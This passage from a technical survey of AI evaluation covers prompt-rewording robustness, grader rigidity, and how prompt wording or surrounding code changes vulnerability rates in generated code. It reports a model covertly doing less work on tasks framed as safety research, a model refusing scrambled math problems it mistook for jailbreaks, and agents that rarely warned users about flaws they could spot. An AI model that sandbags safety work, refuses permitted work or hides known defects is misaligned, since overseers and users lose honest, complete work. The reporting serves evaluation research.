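Rabanser and colleagues think current agents need separate stability tests because they still fail many realistic tasks. They accept that perfect accuracy would make these tests unnecessary, since a model that solves every task on every run is also perfectly consistent, but they expect harder benchmarks to keep replacing the ones that models master.

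The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. If average accuracy is *a*, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. If that score is typical of its runs, the minimum is about 0.91, so measuring its outcome consistency on that benchmark would add little.

Even at high accuracy, variation between runs matters to someone who repeats a job many times. A model with a 97.6% chance of success on each run completes 20 runs without a failure only 62% of the time. If its failures were confined to 2.4% of the tasks, it would complete all 20 runs on each of the others. High accuracy on the tested wording also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on untested ones. Accuracy in secure coding is far lower, since the best agent on LSCBench wrote working and secure code in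 only 25.1% of its attempts.

Another objection is that people sometimes want variation. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use, and Haase and colleagues chose a creative task because varied answers are part of the goal. An agent that tries different routes may also get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that evaluators can leave out measures that don't fit the use, or give them less weight.

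For code, measuring results instead of text mostly removes the conflict. A developer may welcome different designs for a program but will rarely want some runs to produce secure code and others vulnerable code.

### Writing rewordings that keep the meaning

A rewording test is fair only if the correct answer stays the same. Messing requires all wordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that adds a request for step-by-step reasoning or changes the output format changes more than the wording, so its effect belongs in a separate comparison.

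Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write rewordings at several levels, from swapped synonyms to complete conversational rewrites, and told it to preserve all the information. They stored the rewordings for reuse. Their main results use a "naturalistic" level, which imitates real typing with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. For example, a formal question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The protocol includes a filter for very short outputs but describes no separate check that the rewordings kept the original meaning.

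A rewording can change a request's meaning even when the rewriter is instructed to preserve it. In one example, a customer "would like to depart after 11 AM", and a conversational rewrite says "nothing before 11 AM please", which turns a preference into a firm condition. If the only available flight leaves at 10:30, booking it might be reasonable under the original request but wrong under the new one.

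An evaluator can check whether a rewording has changed the task by listing every fact and condition that affects the answer, then comparing the rewording against the list. For code, the list should include function names, arguments, file formats and required error messages. If a prompt asks for code to "unpack" an archive, a rewording can say "extract", but if the tests call a function named `unpack`, the prompt must still give that name. It also helps to have someone who hasn't seen the original write down what the rewording asks for, because a person who knows the intended meaning easily overlooks an ambiguity.

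The evaluator should finalize the rewordings before testing any model and give every model the same ones. If nearly all models fail one wording of a task, reviewers should check whether it changed the task's meaning and remove it only if it did. Discarding rewordings just because they are difficult would make the models look more robust than they are.

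## How far rewording moves scores, and how much of it the grader causes

When a model scores lower on reworded questions, it may have given more wrong answers, or the grader may have marked correct answers wrong because of their form. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Some think language models are brittle, meaning that harmless changes to a prompt make them fail, while others think much of this apparent brittleness comes from graders that match answers too rigidly.

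The case for brittleness began with studies that tried several versions of the same prompt. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of them. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing capitalisation, spacing or the labels on answer options could shift scores considerably, whatever the model's size. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found that rephrasing a task's instructions could reverse the order of two models. In 2025, Eliya Habba and colleagues released DOVE, a large dataset of model answers under many such variations.

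Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that changing the order of the answer options, or the method of reading off the model's choice, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. That method is part of the grader, so even in the early evidence, score changes could come from the grader as well as from how the question was presented.

### Fifteen ways to change a prompt

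Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In the October 2026 version, they make 15 kinds of change to the prompts, in four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete small words such as "of".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or explains the question.
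- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, replace words, rearrange sentences or rewrite the question freely.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
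| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For seven of the eight models, typos and padding lowered scores far more than paraphrases, which took off at most 1.2 points. The exception, GPT-5, lost 5.7 points to paraphrases and almost nothing to padding, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so its usual settings might give a different result.

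The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest model in the table. Quotation marks around the prompt cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. This is weak evidence of how much rewording would affect a current flagship model. The typo test also gives each word a 50% chance of an error, far higher than in most people's typing.

The paraphrase figures may err in the other direction. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. People's own rephrasings could be harder to follow.

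### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the changes to the prompt. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly. The total variance of its right and wrong answers is then

$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ across questions}}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

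The brittleness score is the share of the variance in a model's correctness that comes from how questions are worded rather than how difficult they are. It is 0 if the model answers every version of half the questions correctly and fails every version of the rest, and 1 if it answers half the versions of every question correctly. The score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

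For a model with 80% accuracy, a brittleness score of one half means that two randomly drawn versions of the same question give different results about 16% of the time. It doesn't mean that wording determines half of the model's accuracy.

The score can't separate the effect of wording from chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. The model from the earlier example, which has an 80% chance of solving any task however the user words it, would have a brittleness score close to 100%, because its results would vary by chance among the versions of every question. Romanou and colleagues therefore call the wording part an upper bound. They assume that repeat runs vary little at near-deterministic settings, but results can differ even at temperature 0.

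The score also depends on which changes the evaluator includes. Harsher typos would raise every model's score, so evaluators can use it to compare models tested on the same changes, but it isn't a fixed property of any model.

### Rigid graders

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grader. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instructions, the labels of the answer options and the way the prompt asked for an answer, but not the question.

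They graded the results in two ways. The first was the usual automatic grading, in which software compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, and extracted the answers to open questions to compare them with the reference answers. In the second, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

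On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates under the usual grading method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

Rankings became steadier too. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. Each row compares the two graders on the same models:

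| Benchmark | Customary grader | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the usual grader was already stable. It simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can accept a correct answer in several forms. Careful rules therefore worked as well as a language model for grading answers with a clear mathematical form.

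The improvement on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is less complete than the paper's headline suggests. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90, but that includes three commercial models that the usual method couldn't grade. For the four open-weight models alone, the correlation was only 0.50, so their ranking still depended heavily on the template.

For each benchmark, people also graded one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates matter little, but the verdict changed at least once for the other 27%. On MATH, where the answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, it changed for 32% of the questions. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each template produced only one answer per question.

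Rigid grading explains much of the instability in average scores and rankings across templates, but not why people marked some of a model's answers to the same question right and others wrong.

A language model can also be an unstable grader. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether rewording a judge's instructions changes the score it gives the same answer. When judges compare two answers, the order of the answers can affect the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that order affected most judges' verdicts more often on a harder benchmark, although it affected those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less often. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of comparing a response with a known answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed their results.

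### What the grader could explain in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues always ask for the same answer format. The model may reason freely but must then put the letter of its choice in a marked answer field, which is all the grader reads. A rigid grader can therefore lower the score only if a change to the prompt makes the model omit the field or fill it in wrongly.

That probably happened with padding in the weaker models. When the prompt included a few solved examples, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model this far below that probably failed to give an answer the grader could read on many questions. It may still have failed the user, who asked for a particular format, but the score doesn't show that it lost the ability to answer.

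The losses from typos are harder to attribute to the grader. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which they couldn't extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points, or 2.4 when it reasoned step by step. In the main results, the average loss from the same three changes is 5.1 points, so unreadable answers may account for part of that loss. Some of the difference could also arise because the main results weight each benchmark equally, while the separate analysis appears to pool all the questions.

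HumanEval, the programming benchmark by Chen and colleagues, grades code by running it, so rigid matching can't explain the results. Word-level changes to the prompts reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied damaged text from the prompts into their programs, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which doesn't run.

But this doesn't show that rewording a request ruins a model's programming, because HumanEval prompts contain code, and splitting a variable or function name damages part of the specification. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check whether their riskiest changes preserved the information needed to answer. It found only five failures in 2,400 samples, but those samples came from the multiple-choice benchmarks.

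Grading failures explain the losses from padding in weak models better than they explain the other losses. Typos seem to cause a real but modest loss in a strong model. Paraphrases barely change most models' scores, but GPT-5 does lose points on them, and the cause is still unknown. Anyone with the saved answers could settle much of this easily by regrading them with a more flexible grader. New evaluations should report answers the grader can't read separately from wrong ones.

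### Whether rankings survive

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This matters even to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, and who could ignore a drop that affected all models equally. The figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts a swap between two adjacent models as a changed ranking.

Adding quotation marks reduced Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0%, which put it behind the smaller Qwen3-4B at 68.5%. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, but only 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. If these additions mostly affect whether weaker models use the answer field, the largest changes in ranking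 reflect how models format answers more than what they know.

More reassuringly, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that paraphrasing questions usually lowered scores but hardly changed how models ranked on any of six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and tested 34 models, most of them small by current standards. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions and only one did better.

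They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. τ was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped.

Kostić and colleagues found that the answer depends on the benchmark. They tested 23 models on questions in which a language model had replaced words with synonyms or changed the sentence structure:

| Benchmark | τ with synonyms | τ with new sentence structure |
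|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a text) | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (written answers to medical cases) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Even at a τ of 0.87, only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. Kostić and colleagues still call leaderboards brittle, because individual models can move several places. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when words were replaced with synonyms.

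The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because small changes in score can reorder models that are close together but not models that are far apart. Lunardi and colleagues tested models with average accuracies from 24% to 87%. The models Kostić and colleagues tested ranged from 13% to 86% on MMLU, but 15 of the 23 were within six points of each other on AMEGA's 50-point scale, and about one point separated 8th place from 12th on SQuAD's word-overlap score.

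Buyers usually choose among models with similar scores, so a high τ across a wide field offers them little reassurance. Rewording the tasks could easily change the ranking of the four flagship models that scored within 1.4 points of each other on DeepSWE.

AMEGA's rankings were among the least stable even though a language model graded the answers, so flexible grading doesn't guarantee stable rankings. But AMEGA has only 135 questions, so chance may explain part of the instability.

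Faulty rewordings can also exaggerate the drop in scores. Synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, while changes in sentence structure lowered them by 1.6. But in one of the study's questions, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which makes the question harder even for a person who knows the subject. Larger models lost more points on MMLU, perhaps because they had learned more of the terms that the synonyms replaced.

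Lunardi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the answer options unchanged. Still, models on average gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions across the six wordings. As in the human check by Hua and colleagues, the ranking can stay steady while many individual answers change.

### Reworded and renumbered math problems

Math word problems suit these tests because an evaluator can change a problem's story while keeping its structure. In GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned grade-school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The changes affected models' scores, and new numbers affected them more than new names. Many people cited the result as evidence that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

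Changing a name in a problem only rewords it, but changing a number usually changes the correct answer. A renumbered problem tests whether the model can apply the method again or has memorised the original solution. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, so an evaluator should report results for name changes and number changes separately.

The effect is small in a more recent model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the modified problems than on the originals, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. Letting it write and run Python code didn't make it more robust.

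Grade-school problems are now easy for most models, so harder ones are more informative. *Magenta* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase all 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American math competition for high-school students, without changing the quantities or the answers. It then checked each paraphrase with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80% to 70%. These drops amount to one problem and three problems respectively, and either could be due to chance.

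The same two models solved every problem in both wordings when they used Magenta, a system that combines their reasoning with checks in the formal language Lean. Rewording therefore didn't change their scores on these problems, but this result doesn't show how the system would do on harder ones.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops. It transforms AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The transformations include reversing the letters of every word, mixing two problems together and writing the text back and forth through a grid. For nearly all of them, the prompt explains how to recover the original. Golikov and colleagues ran each problem eight times on commercial models and 16 times on open-weight ones, so chance affects their averages less than it would affect a single run.

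Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for several open-weight models. These changes are more like puzzles than rewordings, since the model must unscramble the text before it can start on the mathematics. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran horizontally through a grid and 65% when it ran vertically. All the models did relatively well on the changes closest to ordinary language, such as adding "not not" before a word.

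Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Its score is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability, but the refusals still matter to a user who needs an answer, so an evaluation should count them separately from wrong answers.

On GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems behind GSM-Symbolic, Romanou and colleagues found that padding reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama 3.3-70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Adding a persona or other text raised Llama's score by almost 12 points. The researchers attribute Qwen's losses to unstable reasoning. But such additions can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so Llama's gain suggests that they may have affected how it presented its answers.

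On present evidence, faithful rewording lowers strong models' mathematics scores only slightly. This evidence is limited because the tests closest to ordinary rewording either use easy problems or include only 30 problems.

### The same work in a different context

A model's performance can also change when the problem's wording stays the same. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated math problems into one prompt and graded only the last. All five open-weight models they tested did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt.

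A task's apparent purpose can matter too. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on some coding tasks when they appeared to be part of safety research. In the main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list for such work, compared with about 16% when the work looked like research to make models more capable.

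IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI matched the tasks by using technically identical code in both versions and changing only the comments, documentation, and names of variables and functions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did about equally well on both versions.

Open refusals explain little of Astra's gap, which was still 5 points without them. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every run in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the doubts contributed, although the excluded runs may also have been on tasks that Astra found difficult for other reasons. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research.

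This changes the context, because the model can see from the new names and comments what the work is for. Unlike a rewording, that can be a good reason to respond differently. For example, an open refusal may be appropriate if the purpose is to train a model to evade monitoring. Astra's behaviour was a problem because it often did less without telling the user.

A benchmark with one fixed prompt per task can't reveal whether a task's stated purpose lowers the score. If a task appears only as safety research, a score of 10% makes it look difficult. Repeat runs and faithful rewordings would give similar scores, because they keep the same purpose. In the variance split that Romanou and colleagues use, any loss caused by the stated purpose would count as item difficulty. Detecting that loss requires matched pairs of tasks with the same technical content and grading but different stated purposes.

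## Vulnerability rates when the request is reworded

The rewording tests described so far score only whether the answer is right. To find out whether a different phrasing would have led a model to write an insecure program instead of a secure one, an evaluator has to reword the prompt and test the security of the new program. Researchers have only recently started to do this.

### One changed letter

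Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made small random changes to the prompts in CWEval, which tests every program for both function and security. There were three kinds of change:

- replacing one character with a random letter
- replacing three characters of one token with random letters
- replacing a whole token with one of the ten that the model represents most similarly

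Every token in the prompts received six changes of each kind. The prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and programming language, so each had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 changed versions. Three open-weight coding models (CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B) wrote the programs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, at temperature 0.

In the archive task described earlier, DeepSeek-Coder checked the path of every entry before unpacking with the original prompt. After a single random change turned "otherwise," into "otherwiseV" in a sentence about what the function should return, the model left out the path check, which made the program vulnerable.

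The original program wasn't completely safe either. Its check compares paths character by character, so if the destination is `/srv/uploads`, an entry that leads to `/srv/uploads-old` would pass. The program counted as secure because it withstood the benchmark's attack.

At most positions in a prompt, only a few of the 18 changes altered the security result. Sternfeld and colleagues count a weakness type as affected if at least ten changed prompts, about half a percent of the versions, gave a different result. A model can therefore be affected on many weakness types and still give the same result almost every time. Changes that altered the result made the code less secure more often than they improved it, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Changes in the middle of the prompt were the most harmful.

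Chance explains little of this variation. When the researchers ran each original prompt three times, only two of the 324 combinations of model and task gave mixed results. They also repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, with ten programs per prompt, and counted only differences too large to attribute to chance. The results were similar overall.

Rigid answer matching explained much of the instability in multiple-choice scores, but it can't explain these results, because CWEval runs the program. The grader could still fail to find the program in a badly formatted reply, but then the functional tests would fail too. Sternfeld and colleagues separately counted the cases where security changed but the functional result didn't, and found them in all three models.

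The study has two larger limits. People don't reword requests with random letters, and some of the changes alter the task. In one prompt, an example shows the input `subdomain` producing an address that contains `subdomain`. If a random letter changes only one of the two, the example contradicts itself. Changes to these words often made Qwen3-Coder leave out a check on the input.

The models are also well behind today's best. Qwen3-Coder, the strongest of the three, wrote working and secure programs for between 33% and 56% of the tasks, depending on the language, compared with 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Qwen3-Coder was also the least affected by the changes, so today's best models may be affected even less. But size doesn't guarantee this, since the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss was affected more than a Qwen model with 3 billion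 parameters. Nobody has published the same test on a leading commercial model, and doing so would require generating more than 200,000 programs.

Sternfeld and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a vulnerability before the model writes any code. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random secure case above a random insecure one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.75 for flaws that a programmer prevents by adding a check, such as SQL injection, and 0.67 for flaws that depend on one setting, such as a weak encryption key. They suggest that a model determines the general structure of a function before it starts writing, but determines individual settings as it reaches them. A tool that warns users about risky prompts would therefore work better for missing checks, though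 with these AUCs it would often be wrong.

### Rewordings that people might write

Vallez and colleagues found a clearer example by replacing ordinary English words with synonyms. They asked CodeLlama 34B for a small web application that greets the user by name, using a page template from the Jinja library. One prompt asked for "a single route" and another for "a solitary route", with similar swaps elsewhere in the prompt. The model wrote 25 programs for each prompt. All 25 were vulnerable to cross-site scripting with the first wording and none with the second.

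With the first prompt, the model set up Jinja itself and never turned on the option that makes a visitor's text harmless. With the second, it used a function from the web framework Flask that does this by default. The split of 25 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance, but this is a selected example from an older model, and other requests gave nearly the same vulnerability rate in every wording.

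Evaluators can collect realistic wordings from users. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy et al., 2025) found 82,843 conversations containing generated code in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users rarely asked about security. A language model can also imitate users' wording. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* includes an instruction to turn a code comment into a short question a student might ask. Another of its instructions asks for a prompt that would lead to a particular vulnerability. Such prompts are useful for testing a defence against hostile prompts, but they don't measure the effect of rewording, because they may add a request for the insecure behaviour.

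### When the new prompt contains less information

Users also differ in how precisely they specify a task. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity. The clearest version reads like an expert's specification, while the least clear gives only a general goal, sometimes with contradictions. No version mentions security, and all are about the same length. Insecure code became steadily more common as the prompts became less clear.

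This is a realistic risk, but not an effect of wording alone. By the third level, the prompts leave out details such as how to validate the function's inputs, and attackers often exploit missing validation. To test wording separately, Wang and colleagues also wrote two variants of every prompt with the same meaning and level of clarity. One changes the words and sentence structure, and the other reorders the information.

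Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, tried to find out which parts of a sentence matter. They took 150 programming requests and used a grammar parser to remove one phrase or clause at a time, which gave 4,320 shortened prompts for each of three languages. Three open-weight models wrote the programs, and CodeQL checked them. In Python, the vulnerability rates were:

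| Model | Original prompts | Shortened prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4 | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Athene-V2 72B | 37.3% | 39.1% |

By the paper's counts, the Python rate was higher for the shortened prompts, although the text describes it as lower. In C, fewer than 2% of the programs had a CodeQL alarm with either kind of prompt. The low C rate probably reflects what CodeQL can detect as well as how safe the code was. Almost half of Qwen3-Coder's working C programs from CWEval failed when Sternfeld and colleagues attacked them.

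Cicalese and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about position, that the end of a prompt contains conditions that keep the code safe. When they removed something from the sixth sentence of a Python prompt, all the resulting programs from Qwen and Phi-4 were vulnerable, as were 86% of those from Athene.

But only a long prompt has a sixth sentence to remove. The study compares programs from the prompts that lost their sixth sentence with programs from all the other shortened prompts, not with programs from the full versions of the same prompts. If the few long requests describe programs that models nearly always write insecurely, the rate would be close to 100% whichever sentence the researchers removed. The published percentages fit a group of only 22 prompts, which may come from just a few requests.

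The same problem affects the results for types of phrase. When words such as "how" or "where" were removed, vulnerability rates in Python were 70% to 85%, but these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 27 prompts. Comparing each shortened prompt with its own original would show whether removing the words made a difference. Cicalese and colleagues have published their data, so this comparison is still possible.

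An evaluation can usefully include vague and shortened prompts, since people write them, but it should report their results separately from those of faithful rewordings.

### Insecure code nearby

A coding agent reads the project it is working on as well as the request. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) kept the request the same and changed the security of the surrounding code. It tested models much closer to the current frontier than those in the rewording studies.

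In the first experiment, three agents each built web applications for 96 tasks. The project was either empty or already contained up to five finished applications that the task didn't require. Each of these neighbouring applications had a secure and an insecure version. Compared with an empty project, the joint pass rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours and 4.4 points higher with secure ones.

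The effect was much larger when the agent had to rely on the existing code. In the second experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the code around a known memory flaw in real C and C++ projects and asked five agents to write the missing code. Each of the 20 tasks had a secure version, in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check, and an insecure version, in which it didn't. On average, the share of successful solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

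These tasks count a solution as working if the project compiles, so a function that does nothing could pass. This may make both rates too high but is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The tasks also come from places where the project contains similar code to copy. An automated search found such code for 253 of the 804 flaws it covered, so the average effect across all code would probably be smaller.

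The instructions changed how much the agents copied. Across the five agents, the gap between the secure and insecure versions was:

| Added instruction | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 25–49 |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39–55 |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11–32 |

Many developers tell an agent to follow the project's style, and here that instruction made insecure code more common in insecure projects. Asking the agent to follow security best practices helped but didn't solve the problem. When told to do so, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt in the secure version and in 68% of attempts in the insecure one.

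The agents could often identify flaws in their own code when asked, but they rarely warned the user when they first delivered it. When three agents were asked to review a vulnerable solution they had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When they were instead asked why they had written the code that way, their explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user on delivery most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five agents never did.

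An earlier experiment found no benefit from secure examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, describes a test with 200 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Models given the repaired code reproduced vulnerabilities as often as those given the vulnerable code. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues chose nearby code that performs the same operation as the missing part, so the agent could copy the check directly.

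Even a description of the customer may affect how often a model writes vulnerable code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reports adding phrases to the general instructions that come before a user's request. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without an added phrase, and in 27.2% when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The tasks were the same, and the location was irrelevant to them.

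The 27.2% rate is probably too high. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the instructions with 250 programs each and picked out one of the worst results, and such results are partly due to chance. The grader was also a language model, which agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample. Still, CrowdStrike found significant increases in the vulnerability rate for several phrases that the Chinese government is likely to consider sensitive. CrowdStrike suggests that training on political rules may have taught the model to associate these phrases with bad behaviour.

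To detect these effects, or those of a task's apparent purpose, an evaluator needs matched versions like the ones Sun and colleagues prepared. Without them, a security score applies only to projects as safe as the ones in the test.

### Prompt Exposure

An evaluator who tests eleven wordings, with 25 programs for each, has hundreds of verdicts on a single task. Vallez and colleagues combine them into a score called Prompt Exposure, which also accounts for how severe the flaw is and how likely people are to use each wording.

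The study was meant to produce a number that developers could publish with a new model, since releases rarely report results on even the oldest security benchmarks, such as Asleep at the Keyboard. Fifteen versions of open-weight models were given Python tasks from that benchmark. CodeQL found vulnerabilities in between 10.4% and 37.4% of the models' valid programs, even though the tasks had been public for up to four years.

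The score starts with severity, for which they use the weakness type's typical CVSS score. They take the *n* vulnerabilities of that type published between January and September 2025 and calculate an exponential average:

$$S = \log_b\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b^{\,\text{CVSS}_i}\right)$$

The base *b* determines how much weight severe vulnerabilities get. With base 2, each additional CVSS point doubles a vulnerability's weight. Two vulnerabilities rated 4 and 8 have an ordinary average of 6, but their exponential average is the base-2 logarithm of (16 + 256)/2, or 7.1. Typical severities in the study range from 6.4 for cross-site scripting to 8.8 for unsafe deserialization.

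For each wording, the chance of vulnerable code, *P*, is the number of vulnerable programs divided by the number of valid ones. A program is valid if it compiles or has correct syntax, even if it doesn't do what was requested. If a wording produces no valid programs, *P* is 0.

The likelihood of the wording, *R*, is an estimate of how natural the prompt sounds. It depends on perplexity, which measures how hard another language model finds it to predict the text. The formula turns a low perplexity into a high likelihood:

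$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\text{perplexity}-20)/10}}$$

A prompt with a perplexity of 10 has a likelihood of 0.73, and one with a perplexity of 40 has a likelihood of 0.12. Weighting prompts by likelihood reduces the influence of strange prompts that hardly anyone would type. But likelihood only roughly approximates how often people use a wording, and measuring that would require data from real users.

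Prompt Exposure (PE) combines the three quantities for the original prompt and its *N* rewordings:

$$\text{PE} = \max\left(0,\ \log_b\left(\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{y} b^{\,S_y}\, P_y\, R_y\right)\right)$$

*P* and *R* multiply the exponential term and are not part of the exponent. The published results confirm this. Perplexity is never below 1, so *R* can't exceed 0.87. If *P* and *R* were in the exponent, a path-traversal task with a severity of 7.7 could score at most 6.7, but several models score 7.0 on one.

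Suppose that a flaw has a severity of 8, that there are three wordings, each with a likelihood of 1, and that the base is 2. Since 2⁸ is 256, each wording contributes 256 times its chance of vulnerable code:

| Chance of vulnerable code in each wording | Contributions | Average | Prompt Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0, 128 and 256 | 128 | 7.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 | 128, 128 and 128 | 128 | 7.0 |

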